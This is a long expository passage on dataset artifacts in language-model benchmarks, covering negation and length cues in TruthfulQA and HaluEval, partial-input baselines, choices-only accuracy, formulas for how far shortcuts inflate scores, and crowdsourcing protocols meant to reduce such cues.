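Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, explain how the problem arose. Evans and Lin had helped create the original benchmark, which was mainly for answers that models write in their own words. It needed many paraphrases of each wrong answer so that a judge could recognise that answer in different wordings. In the original multiple-choice version, a program calculated the probability a model assigned to each answer separately and took the most probable as the model's choice. Later users showed models all the options together, so the models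 could compare them.

Evans, Chua and Lin released a new version with two options per question. They chose each wrong answer by hand to express the misconception, and matched its format and length to the right answer's where they could. They also argued that models had not exploited the old version much. If the extra options had helped, capable models should have scored higher on the old version than on the new one, but nearly all scored lower.

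This argument rules out only a large benefit from the odd-one-out trick, because guessing succeeds half the time with two options and less than a quarter of the time in the old version. A model that knew 60% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 80% on the new version and about 69% on the old one. The trick could add ten points to its old-version score, and it would still do better on the new version. Evans and colleagues nevertheless recommended switching, since future models might exploit the flaw.

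### Judging answers by six features

The new version of TruthfulQA still contained a clue. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, reduced each answer to six numbers that carry almost no information about its subject. The table shows them for two answers to the question "Can water be turned into wine?" from the older version:

| Feature | "No, water cannot be turned into wine" | "Yes, water can be turned into wine" |
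|---|---|---|
| Begins with a negation | Yes | No |
| Number of negations | 2 | 0 |
| Hedges, such as "may" or "typically", per word | 0 | 0 |
| Number of words | 7 | 7 |
| Average word length, in letters | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Different words as a share of all words | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The answers are equally long, but only the right one contains a negation. Namjoo and colleagues fed the six features into a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

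p(answer is correct) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = β₀ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + β₆z₆

Each z is one of the six features, rescaled so that all six have the same spread, and each β is a weight that the program learns from examples. The researchers split the 790 questions into five parts for training and testing, as Brown and colleagues did with VSI-Bench. They kept both answers to a question in the same part, so the program never trained on one answer and was then tested on the other.

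The program judged 68.9% of the 1,580 answers correctly without seeing the questions, where guessing would score 50%. Namjoo and colleagues note that this exceeds the highest score on one public TruthfulQA leaderboard in May 2026 (66.9%), but the comparison is not very informative. The leaderboard tests something different, as they acknowledge, and its top entry was a model with only 8 billion parameters. The program judged each answer separately. If it had chosen between the two answers to each question, its score might have been higher, as happened with the story endings.

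Negation count was by far the most useful feature. Without it, accuracy fell to 62.5%, and with both negation features removed, it fell to 58.2%. Removing the word count lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, which suggests that Evans and colleagues had matched the lengths fairly well. Right answers average 9.4 words and wrong ones 8.6.

A few common words account for most of the negation clue. "No" occurs in 195 right answers and 49 wrong ones, "not" in 96 and 38, and "nothing" in 61 right answers and no wrong ones. About 25% of right answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of wrong ones. A program that labeled an answer right if it began with a negation and wrong otherwise would score (25 + 94) / 2 = 59.5%.

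### Whether negation is a fair clue

Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge an objection to treating negation as a flaw. TruthfulQA is about misconceptions, and a negative answer is often the natural way to reject one. For example, "Nothing" is an apt reply to a question about what happens if you do something superstition forbids. But they argue that a general test of truthfulness still shouldn't reveal so much through its wording.

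The objection shows that the individual answers are good, but not that the dataset as a whole is a good test. The right answer in TruthfulQA is often negative because the questions were chosen to cover things that people wrongly believe. The surplus of "yes" answers after "Is there a clock" in the original VQA also came from the choice of questions. A model that rejected every claim would do well on many TruthfulQA questions, but would be wrong whenever a surprising claim was true.

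To test whether classifiers learn this pattern, Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 pairs of answers that reversed it. The false answers began with a negation, contained a hedge and were longer, while the true ones were short and positive. The six-feature program, trained on TruthfulQA, got every pair wrong. Nine other classifiers were trained on the same dataset using text representations from existing language models, and five scored below 50% on the reversed pairs, with the lowest at 26.7%.

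The strange wording may have caused some of these errors. One false answer reads "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice", which starts with a negation but makes a positive claim. A second language model checked 111 pairs to see whether the rewriting had changed what the false answers claimed, and flagged 40. Namjoo and colleagues kept these pairs after confirming that the true answers were true and the false ones false. The experiment tested classifiers trained on TruthfulQA's answers, so it does not show that a chatbot uses negation when simply asked the questions.

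The six-feature program scored 59.5% on another 131 pairs, for which a language model wrote ordinary answers to factual questions. The clue is therefore weaker outside TruthfulQA but doesn't disappear.

### Comparing the clues across datasets

Accuracy is a poor way to compare datasets because it depends on how many answers are wrong. In OpenBookQA, three of the four options for each question are wrong, so a program that rejects every option is right 75% of the time. The six-feature program scored exactly that. Namjoo and colleagues therefore compared datasets by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one:

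AUC = p(score of right answer > score of wrong answer) + ½ p(the two scores are equal)

Suppose a program gives three right answers scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two wrong answers scores of 0.5 and 0.3. The right answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A program that cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

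These are the results for some of the datasets in the audit. For MultiNLI and SNLI, the program judged hypotheses without their premises.

| Dataset | AUC | Who wrote the wrong answers or the hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | 0.973 | ChatGPT |
| MedHallu | 0.821 | A language model |
| TruthfulQA, two options | 0.715 | The benchmark's authors |
| MultiNLI | 0.641 | Crowdworkers |
| SNLI | 0.591 | Crowdworkers |
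| OpenBookQA | 0.542 | Crowdworkers |
| PIQA | 0.509 | Human annotators |

HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise false answers. ChatGPT wrote two false answers to each question and then picked the more plausible one (*HaluEval*, 2023). Its instructions included an example in which the right answer, "U.S. Highway 60", and the false one, "U.S. Highway 70", were equally long. But in the finished dataset, false answers average 11.2 words and right ones 2.3, probably because ChatGPT tended to answer in sentences. When Namjoo and colleagues removed the length-related features, the AUC dropped from 0.973 to 0.544. Another benchmark, HaluBench, inherited the problem by taking 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval.

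Length can be a real sign that a model is wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which reported HaluEval's length pattern before Namjoo and colleagues did, found that false answers also tend to be longer when models answer questions normally, and that length alone often detected them as well as more elaborate methods did. In HaluEval, though, the right answers are existing reference answers and the false ones come from ChatGPT, so length mainly distinguishes reference answers from ChatGPT's. MedHallu similarly uses conclusions from an existing medical dataset as right answers and model-written text as wrong ones. Length explains less there, since word count alone gives an AUC of 0.710, compared with 0.821 for all six features.

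The two highest values belong to datasets with model-written wrong answers, but mixing sources may contribute as much as using a model. For PIQA, which asks how to achieve everyday physical goals, the same person wrote both a correct solution and a subtly wrong "trick". *PIQA* (2019) reports that the two sometimes differ by a single word and have almost identical length distributions.

A dataset with a low AUC may still contain clues. Changing one word in a PIQA solution may hardly affect the six features, even if that word often appears in wrong answers. On SNLI, the features labelled only 55.8% of the hypotheses correctly, while Gururangan and colleagues' word-based classifier did better even with three labels to choose from. TruthfulQA also has clues that the six features miss, since a language model fine-tuned on the options alone has reached 83% on the two-option version. Namjoo and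 colleagues released a smaller set of 476 TruthfulQA questions on which the six features are of little use, but they warn that other clues may remain.

The same clue can also indicate different things in different datasets. The longest answer is more likely to be right in TVQA and wrong in HaluEval. Negation suggests a right answer in TruthfulQA, a contradiction in SNLI and an unanswerable question in SQuAD 2.0.

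### Models that prefer long options

Even a model that has never trained on a dataset could benefit from its length clue if the model already favours long options. Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, tested this with pictures of birds, dogs, cars, aircraft and food. A model had to choose the right description of each picture from four. GPT-4o had rewritten the descriptions in long and short versions, so the researchers could vary the length of the right option. These are some of the results, in %, for descriptions that did not name the species or breed:

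| Model and pictures | All options long | All options short | Only the right option short | Only the right option long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, birds | 71.2 | 62.8 | 45.2 | 92.8 |
| GPT-4o, dogs | 86.1 | 75.6 | 55.8 | 97.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, birds | 65.3 | 54.5 | 54.5 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, dogs | 68.1 | 69.2 | 57.5 | 86.9 |

Atabuzzaman and colleagues report that, compared with four long options, accuracy across all their models fell by 2 to 38 points when only the right option was short and rose by 1 to 70 points when only the right option was long. But a short description also gives fewer details to check against the picture, so part of the fall may not come from a preference for length. Measured against four short options, which avoids some of this problem, GPT-4o still lost 18 points on birds and 20 on dogs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost none on birds and 12 on dogs.

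Models seem to rely on length more when they are unsure. Blurring the pictures strengthened the preference for long options, and naming the species in each description weakened it. Without the names, GPT-4o scored 48 points higher on birds when only the right option was long than when only the right option was short. Adding the names cut that gap to 16 points.

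## How far artifacts raise reported scores

A preference for long options raises a model's score only on questions that it would otherwise get wrong. Suppose a test has ten questions, and the longest option is right in four of them. A model answers seven questions correctly without relying on length, including three of those four, and picks the longest option on the other three. It scores 80%, compared with 70% if it had left those three blank. Always picking the longest option would score 40% on this test, but the preference adds only ten points to this model's score. It would add nothing if the model could already answer all four questions where the longest option is right.

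A shortcut inflates a model's score by the difference between the reported score and the score the model would get if the shortcut stopped working but the questions were otherwise unchanged. Researchers can't observe the second score directly, because removing a clue usually makes questions easier or harder in other ways too. They therefore rely on indirect evidence, most often from tests that withhold part of the input.

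### Leaving out the passage or the question

A partial-input baseline is a model that has to answer with part of the input missing, like the classifier that labelled SNLI's hypotheses without their premises. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, built such baselines for five reading datasets. To make the question useless, they paired each passage with a random question. To make the passage useless, they replaced it with random words and scattered the possible answers among them. They then trained existing models on the altered data. These are some of the results, in F1 for SQuAD and % accuracy for the rest:

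| Dataset | Source of the questions | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, verbs | Sentences from children's books with a word removed | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Children's Book Test, names | The same | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Who-did-What | News sentences with a name removed | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | News highlights with a name removed | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
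| SQuAD | Crowdworkers | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

When the missing word was a verb, the model did slightly better without the 20 sentences before the gap. Either the sentence with the gap was enough, or the model was bad at using the others. The fifth dataset, bAbI, consists of short stories and questions that a program generated from templates. On one of its 20 tasks, a model scored 91% without the story and 93% with it.

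SQuAD is the only crowdsourced dataset of the five, and Kaushik and Lipton call it "unusually carefully-designed". The score without the passage is weak evidence for this, since SQuAD's answers are spans of the passage and a model can hardly find one among random words. The score of 14.8 without the question is more informative, because it means a model can rarely tell from the passage alone which phrase the worker had in mind.

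But neither baseline can detect the shortcuts that other researchers found in SQuAD, because those shortcuts require both the question and the passage. One is to answer a "when" question with the only date in the passage, and another is to find the sentence that shares the most words with the question. Weissenborn and colleagues' simpler system, which used little more than these two shortcuts, had already reached an F1 of 56.2.

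### Why a failed baseline does not clear a dataset

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, constructed a dataset to demonstrate the problem. They added one code word to each premise in SNLI and another to each hypothesis, so that the two together gave away the label:

| Code word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
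|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word occurs once with every label, so the code doesn't help a model that sees only the premise or only the hypothesis. But a model that sees both can label every item correctly without understanding any English.

Feng and colleagues then looked for a similar pattern in the real SNLI. A BERT model that saw only the hypotheses labelled 70.1% of them correctly. Adding the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, so the model could now solve 15% of the items that had seemed immune to shortcuts. In one of these items, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the last noun of the premise is "camera". People near cameras in SNLI's captions tend to be smiling, so contradiction is a good guess. Feng and colleagues consider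 such a word useless to a human reader. That may be too strict, since a person who had to guess might also reason that people usually smile for photographs.

A baseline's score also depends on the model used. Ovcharov (2026) tested this in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, using four-option questions from a Ukrainian examination for judges, published by a state commission. He removed the questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 8,128, again without the question text, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-5.6, which was not used to select the questions, scored 51.5%.

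Part of a score like this can come from a tendency to choose a particular letter. Llama 3.1 8B answered A on 92% of the examination questions, and because A was correct more often than any other letter, that tendency alone was enough to score 28.7%. GPT-5.6 still scored 26.5 points above chance after Ovcharov corrected for answer position.

### Training a model on the options alone

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) looked for clues in answer options. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to pick the right option without seeing the question. If a benchmark had no training set, they trained the model on a random half of the test items and tested it on the other half.

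| Benchmark | Who wrote it | Guessing (%) | Options only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two options | Its authors | 50 | 83 |
| MMLU | Writers of student exams | 25 | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro | The same, with extra options by GPT-4 Turbo | 10 | 41 |
| SuperGPQA | Experts with the help of language models | 10 | 34 |
| MMMU-Pro | Extends MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images | 10 | 51 |

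None of these benchmarks is crowdsourced, so the scores suggest that other ways of writing options leave clues too, but they are not evidence about crowdworkers' habits. The model beat guessing by 31 points on MMLU-Pro and by 14 on MMLU, even though MMLU-Pro has more options, which should make guessing harder. This is most likely because the model learned to recognise GPT-4 Turbo's distractors.

The figure for MMMU-Pro may be too high. Chandak and colleagues pooled two versions of the benchmark, and if both contained the same question, a random split could have put one copy in the training half and the other in the test half.

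When prompted with the options alone, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro without fine-tuning and 41% after training on the benchmark's own items. The 41% therefore measures how much of the benchmark a model could learn to solve from the options. Neither figure measures how much artifacts inflated any reported score.

### Turning a shortcut score into points

To convert a shortcut score into an effect on a benchmark result, suppose that a model knows a share k of the answers. On the remaining questions it uses a shortcut that is right with probability s, where guessing would be right with probability c. Then

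score with the shortcut = k + (1 − k) × s

score with guessing = k + (1 − k) × c

points added by the shortcut = (1 − k) × (s − c)

On MMLU-Pro, c is 10%. The table uses 41% for a shortcut that the model has learned from the benchmark, and its last column uses 23% for one that it has not:

| Answers known | Score with guessing | Score with the 41% shortcut | Points added | Points added by the 23% shortcut |
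|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.0% | 70.5% | 15.5 | 6.5 |
| 70% | 73.0% | 82.3% | 9.3 | 3.9 |
| 95% | 95.5% | 97.1% | 1.6 | 0.7 |

The same shortcut adds less as models improve, because they have fewer questions left to guess. It also narrows the gap between models. The models that can answer 50% and 95% of the questions unaided are 40.5 points apart with guessing, but only 26.6 points apart with the 41% shortcut.

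The calculation assumes that the shortcut is as likely to work on a question the model can't answer as on one it can. If so, the shortcut could add at most 9.3 points for a model that can answer 70% of the questions without it, and less if the model doesn't always use it. Without that assumption, the range is much wider. If the 41% of questions that the shortcut solves included every question the model couldn't otherwise answer, the model would score 100%, 27 points more than with guessing. If the shortcut solved only questions the model could already answer, relying on it instead of guessing would leave the score at 70%, three points lower.

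Artifacts probably raise scores less than they would if shortcuts worked equally often on questions a model could and couldn't otherwise answer. In their audit of 12 benchmarks, Balepur and colleagues used three leading models to find questions that could be answered from the options alone. Ten models, given the full questions, averaged 84.5% on these and 69.0% on the others. Clues in the options may explain some of this gap. But easy questions about familiar subjects also tend to have options that a model can choose between without seeing the question, so models would get many of the questions that a shortcut solves right anyway.

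### Whether models ignore the question when they have it

A model that can answer from the options alone may still use the question when it has one. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested this for natural language inference by editing the context of items to create cases that a model without the context was bound to get wrong. Models that saw the full input got most of these cases right.

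Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, ran a similar test on multiple-choice questions, using pairs of questions with the same options but different answers. In one pair, both questions offer "the sun" and "the rain", and each option is right for one of them. A model that uses only the options will choose the same one both times and get exactly one question right.

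Writing such pairs by hand is slow and could introduce new habits of phrasing, so Balepur and Rudinger looked for pairs in six existing datasets of commonsense and science questions. Crowdworkers had written five of these, including CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. A program matched two questions when the right answer to each closely resembled a distractor for the other, so both answers were likely to be plausible for both questions. It assembled a set of 820 questions from 7,611.

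They then ranked 12 language models by accuracy on the original questions and on the paired ones, always giving them both the question and the options. To compare the rankings they used Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs of models)

Tau was 0.88 when the prompt contained five worked examples and 0.91 when it contained ten. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so if there were no ties, four pairs changed order with five examples and three with ten. No model dropped sharply on the paired questions, as one would have if its rank had depended on the options.

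This is good evidence that these models did not rely on the options alone, and that shortcuts did not determine which one scored highest. It doesn't measure how much shortcuts added to their scores, because the ranking would be the same if every model had gained five points from clues in the options. Comparing scores on the two sets doesn't measure this either, because the paired questions have two options and the originals have up to eight.

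Balepur and Rudinger also warn against subtracting a model's choices-only accuracy from its ordinary accuracy to measure its knowledge. A model that can work out an answer from the options alone may also have the knowledge to answer the question, and subtraction would remove that answer from its score.

### When a clue is part of the skill

Ruling out options without the question can also require the ability that a benchmark tests. *CODAH* (Chen, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument about its own 2,801 questions, which ask a model to choose the sensible way to complete a sentence. Most of the question writers were computer science students working for course credit. They earned extra credit if a question fooled BERT on submission, and the same amount again if it still fooled BERT after BERT had trained on other people's questions. This gave students a reason to avoid wording that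 BERT could learn to recognise.

Even so, BERT scored 52.2% when Chen and colleagues trained and tested it on the answers alone, compared with 67.5% on the full questions. GPT-1, an early language model from OpenAI, scored 53.4% and 62.3% respectively. Guessing among the four options would score 25%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the answer-only accuracy could be due to artifacts such as length, but they point out that some wrong answers are absurd in any context. In one, a man phones his mother to say that he is without his phone, and rejecting that answer takes common sense even when the rest of the question is missing.

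Chen and colleagues did not count how many wrong answers were absurd in this way, so their argument could explain a large or small part of the 52.2%. But it does show how treating choices-only accuracy as a shortcut can mislead. With s = 52.2%, the formula above implies that BERT answered only 32% of the questions without guessing or using shortcuts, and that shortcuts added 18.5 points to its score. Those 18.5 points would include any credit BERT earned by correctly rejecting absurd answers such as the impossible phone calls.

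Knowledge of a subject can help in the same way. One question in Ovcharov's Ukrainian examination asks what a person under 14 may do independently. The right answer is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and one distractor replaces "minor" with "various". Anyone who knows the wording of the civil code can recognize the genuine phrase without reading the question. Doing so takes legal knowledge, but the question was meant to test whether a candidate can apply that knowledge.

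*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the reasoning that models write when they choose an answer without seeing the question. One author sorted 180 of these texts by strategy. In some, the model relied on shallow cues, but in others it recalled facts, looked for false statements among the options, or guessed the question and answered that. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, so these texts are better evidence that models can use such strategies than of how often they do.

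### Separating shallow clues from good guesses

Balepur and colleagues built this distinction into their audit. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose an answer from the options alone and then guess the missing question. If the answer was right but the guessed question did not match the real one, they flagged the item as having a shortcut. If it did match, they assumed the model had in effect solved the item properly.

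The table shows results for the five crowdsourced datasets in the audit, and for TruthfulQA and MMLU. The last two columns give the average accuracy of ten models that saw the whole question.

| Dataset | Answered from the options (%) | Flagged as a shortcut (%) | Accuracy on flagged items (%) | Accuracy on other items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 14 | 4 | 70 | 78 |
| OpenBookQA | 51 | 21 | 86 | 87 |
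| PIQA | 88 | 20 | 86 | 92 |
| QASC | 13 | 4 | 55 | 61 |
| SocialIQA | 52 | 23 | 80 | 80 |
| TruthfulQA | 83 | 6 | 60 | 78 |
| MMLU | 49 | 9 | 76 | 80 |

Models did no better on the flagged items in any of these seven datasets, and on TruthfulQA they did 18 points worse. One might expect them to do better on these items if the items had inflated scores. Removing the flagged items from all 12 benchmarks changed no model's average by more than half a point and left the ranking of the ten models unchanged. Removing items with two or more writing errors, such as unclear wording, changed the ranking by up to two places. Balepur and colleagues conclude that choices-only accuracy exaggerates the problem and that bad writing deserves more attention.

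The test for a good guess is lenient, though, because the models chose an answer before guessing the question. A model that picked an option because it contained a negation could still invent a suitable question afterwards, especially in TruthfulQA, where the options often repeat much of the question. The fall from 83% to 6% may therefore reflect how easily the question can be reconstructed more than how the models chose. An automated judge assessed whether two questions matched, and it agreed with human annotators on 82% of the items in a check.

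The accuracy comparison has a weakness too, because items whose question nobody could guess are likely to be unusual, and so harder than average. A clue could raise a model's score on these items from 40% to 60%, and they would still look harder than the rest.

### Hiding the question from smaller models

Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. They masked every word of the question and left the options unchanged, except that they dropped one distractor from each CommonsenseQA item so that every question had four options. The last column below, which is not from their paper, applies the formula for points added, using accuracy with the question masked as s, 25% as c, and the value of k that would produce the full score.

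| Benchmark | Full question (%) | Question masked (%) | Points a shortcut would have added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 83.4 | 26.7 | 0.4 |
| ARC | 91.4 | 40.5 | 2.2 |
| MMLU | 60.2 | 32.5 | 4.4 |
| HellaSwag | 73.3 | 58.0 | 21.0 |

CommonsenseQA has by far the smallest figure, and it is the only one of the four datasets that crowdworkers wrote. ARC and MMLU come from student exams. HellaSwag asks for the best continuation of a short description, and language models wrote its wrong endings. Its 21-point figure is the least trustworthy in the table because a model that rejects an incoherent ending is partly doing the task, as Chen and colleagues argued about CODAH.

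The figure for CommonsenseQA is consistent with the dataset having artifacts. Geva and colleagues found that BERT did much better on questions by a productive CommonsenseQA writer after training on other questions by the same person. A model can learn a writer's habits only by training on the dataset, and Song and Park tested general-purpose models without training them on it. The same artifact can therefore raise the score of a model trained on a dataset and have almost no effect on the score of one that wasn't.

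In another experiment, Song and Park kept the questions visible and the right answers unchanged, but replaced the distractors with the names of unrelated cities. Accuracy rose to between 98.5% and 99.7% on all four benchmarks, a gain of about 38 points for MMLU. Weak distractors can therefore inflate a score without any statistical link between an option's wording and its correctness.

### Taking the options away

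Another way to estimate the effect of options is to remove them. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without options, and defined exploitation as

E = (A_MC − 1/m) − A_FT × (m − 1)/m

Here A_MC is accuracy with the options, A_FT is accuracy on the same questions when the model writes its own answer, and m is the number of options. The formula is equivalent to A_MC − [A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/m], where the bracketed term is the score the model would get by answering the questions it can answer without options and guessing on the rest. If a model scored 60% without options and 80% with four, guessing would account for 10 of the extra 20 points, and E would be the other 10.

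Raman and colleagues found that when models reasoned before seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores were a good guide to how well they answered freely. Large models that could see the options while reasoning scored well above their free-answer results, even after the correction for guessing. Replacing one option with a version of "none of the above" reduced this advantage, which suggests that some of it came from eliminating options. But a model can also use options legitimately, for instance to notice an arithmetic slip when its result isn't listed. E includes this as exploitation, although it has nothing to do with the wording of the options.

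Multiple-choice options can lower a model's score as well as raise it. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) removed the options from HiToM, a test of reasoning about what people believe about each other's beliefs. Models that reason at length before answering did substantially better without them, apparently because they had used their reasoning to justify each option. Qwen3-8B without extended reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0%.

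### Matching free answers to a reference

Free answers are hard to mark, since a right answer can take many forms. Chandak and colleagues had each model answer without options and then asked a second model whether the response meant the same as the reference answer. They call this answer matching. To check it, they measured how well its marks agreed with those of a trusted grader, using a statistic called Scott's pi:

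π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and P_e is the share expected by chance. Pi is 1 when the graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. On mathematics problems, where a program can verify free answers exactly, a matching model with 1.7 billion parameters reached a pi of 0.97 against the program's marks. Marks from a multiple-choice version of the same problems reached 0.26. In 85% of the disagreements, the tested model got the problem right with options and wrong without them.

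Chandak and colleagues also studied questions with answers in words. Two of them graded about 800 responses from each of two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions). Recent models again graded almost as consistently as people did. Model rankings changed when the format switched from multiple choice to free answers. Gemma-3 27B and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek R1's output fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did Llama-4 Scout and WizardLM 2 on GPQA Diamond. Several small commercial models rose, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

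These changes need not conflict with the stable rankings that Balepur and Rudinger found, because the two experiments treated the options differently. Balepur and Rudinger kept the options but made them useless as clues, while Chandak and colleagues removed them, so models had to produce an answer rather than recognise one. Chandak and colleagues suggest that commercial models rose because their makers optimise them for chat, which would affect the ranking even if the options contained no artifacts.

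When models had to write answers without seeing the options, their accuracy on GPQA Diamond also fell by more than 20%, and the best model scored 60%. Much of this drop comes from the loss of lucky guesses, since a model that can write the answer to 60% of the questions would score 70% by guessing the rest from four options. The comparison also covers only part of each benchmark, because it excludes questions that make no sense without their options or have several good answers. This left 126 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, and on MMLU-Pro it favoured science and mathematics over subjects such as law and history.

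### What the different estimates measure

| Estimate | Example | What it measures | Why it may differ from the points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the question, after training on the benchmark | 41% on MMLU-Pro | Clues that a model can learn from the options | Most tested models have not practised on the options, and many would know the answers anyway |
| Accuracy without the question, no training | 23% on MMLU-Pro | What one model can work out from the options | It includes real knowledge and common sense |
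| Same options with different questions | Tau of 0.88 and 0.91 | Whether some models rely on the options more than others do | It cannot detect a gain that all models share |
| Removing flagged items | At most half a point | How much the average depends on those items | The remaining items may be easier or harder |
| Free answers | Over 20% lower on GPQA Diamond | Everything that the options contribute | It includes guessing, and writing an answer is harder than recognising one |

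Estimates from other kinds of dataset have similar limits. Score gaps between questions with and without a common opening, drops on questions by writers not seen in training, and scores on "hard" subsets all involve comparing different questions, which may differ in difficulty. The audit that used six features of the answers measured how well style separates right answers from wrong ones, not how models choose answers.

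Changing only the suspected clue while keeping an item's meaning comes closest to providing the missing second score. Hansen and Søgaard did this by replacing "like" with "love" in their film conversations. F1 barely changed, so the repeated word had added very little to the score. The same experiment is harder with answer options, because rewriting a distractor may also make it more or less plausible.

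## Collecting, filtering and repairing datasets

Hansen and Søgaard could replace "like" because they already knew to look for it, but dataset builders seldom know in advance which habits workers will fall into. The best time to act is while workers are still writing questions, because later remedies either discard questions already paid for or leave faulty ones in the test.

### While people are writing

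Parmar and colleagues found that workers copy the question openings in their instructions, so a dataset builder could show different workers different examples or replace the examples every few hundred questions. The experiment with ten students supports this only indirectly, because it compared showing examples with showing none.

*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) varied the topic instead. Workers wrote pairs of nearly identical sentences in which changing one word reverses the answer. In one pair, Robert wakes at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" has less time (Robert) or more time (Samuel) to get ready for school. Each worker received a random article from the how-to site WikiHow and had to use a word from it. In pilot tests this made the topics much more diverse, but it did not stop workers from repeating a construction. In another pair, a monkey loves some balls and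 ignores some blocks because he found "them" exciting (the balls) or dull (the blocks). A model can answer by matching the pleasant word with the thing the monkey loves, and this works whatever the article's topic.

A builder can also count openings and their answers as the questions arrive. In the earlier example of a worker who discards some "no" questions, the z-statistic reaches 3 after 100 questions, early enough to change the instructions. Daily checks need a stricter threshold because each one is another chance for a false alarm. Workers may also respond to a warning by replacing "how long" with "what is the duration of", which changes the counts of openings without removing the artifact.

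Using different writers for the training and test questions prevents a model from gaining points by recognising a writer, as BERT did in Geva and colleagues' tests on OpenBookQA. But it doesn't remove habits that all the writers share. It is also hard to do when a few people write most of the questions, as in CommonsenseQA, because the test may then reflect the style of only two or three people. Limiting how much each person can write, as Malaviya and colleagues did, avoids that problem.

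### Training the writers

Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to one of four data-collection protocols and collected about 1,500 four-option questions under each protocol. The baseline group only wrote questions about passages. A second group also had to explain what made each question challenging. The other two groups took a tutorial and then wrote questions in three rounds, with feedback after each round and only the best workers continuing. Experts judged the work in one of these groups, while in the other they judged the first round and promoted workers judged the rest.

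To see how guessable the answers were, Nangia and colleagues trained RoBERTa on incomplete versions of the questions and tested it on questions it had not seen. They also tried a rule that used only the length of the options. Guessing would score 25% (all figures in %):

| Protocol | Passage and options | Question and options | Options only | Length rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69.9 | 41.9 | 34.9 | 34.2 |
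| Written explanations | 57.9 | 38.3 | 33.9 | 31.7 |
| Feedback from workers | 57.7 | 43.9 | 35.2 | 31.5 |
| Feedback from experts | 52.0 | 42.8 | 35.7 | 34.3 |

Expert feedback made the answers much harder to guess from the passage without the question, possibly in part because the baseline group often copied options of one or two words from the passage, while the expert group's options averaged 9.1 words and rephrased the passage more. The expert group's questions were also harder in general, but RoBERTa's accuracy was only 7.5 points lower on them than on the baseline group's when the question was included, compared with 18 points lower when it was left out. Those figures come from differently trained models, so the comparison is rough.

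No protocol reduced the score a model could get from the answer options alone. Right answers tended to be longer than wrong ones in all four groups, and always choosing the longest option did about as well as the trained model. People who got feedback on whether their distractors were plausible evidently did not learn to make them as long as the right answer.

It is also unclear how much workers learned from the feedback. Only 20% of the 150 workers who completed the tutorial reached the final round, so selection may explain much of the improvement. It is similarly unclear how much writing explanations helped. In a sample from the group that wrote them, about 48% were copies or near-copies of other explanations, such as "Good and deep knowledge is needed to answer this question". Yet this group's answers were 12 points harder to guess from the passage than the baseline group's. Some of the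 differences between protocols may therefore depend on who was in each group.

The expert protocol cost $3.76 per question, not counting the experts' time, while the baseline cost $1.75. Feedback from other workers cost $5, and the resulting questions were easier for models than the expert group's. The workers who gave feedback agreed with each other much less than the experts did.

These results also show the risk of judging questions by their openings. In samples of 200 questions per group, 15% of the expert group's questions were generic, such as "Which of the following is true?", compared with 3% of the baseline group's. A monitor that looked for repeated openings would have flagged the expert group, which wrote the hardest questions of the four groups.

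### Several questions about the same options

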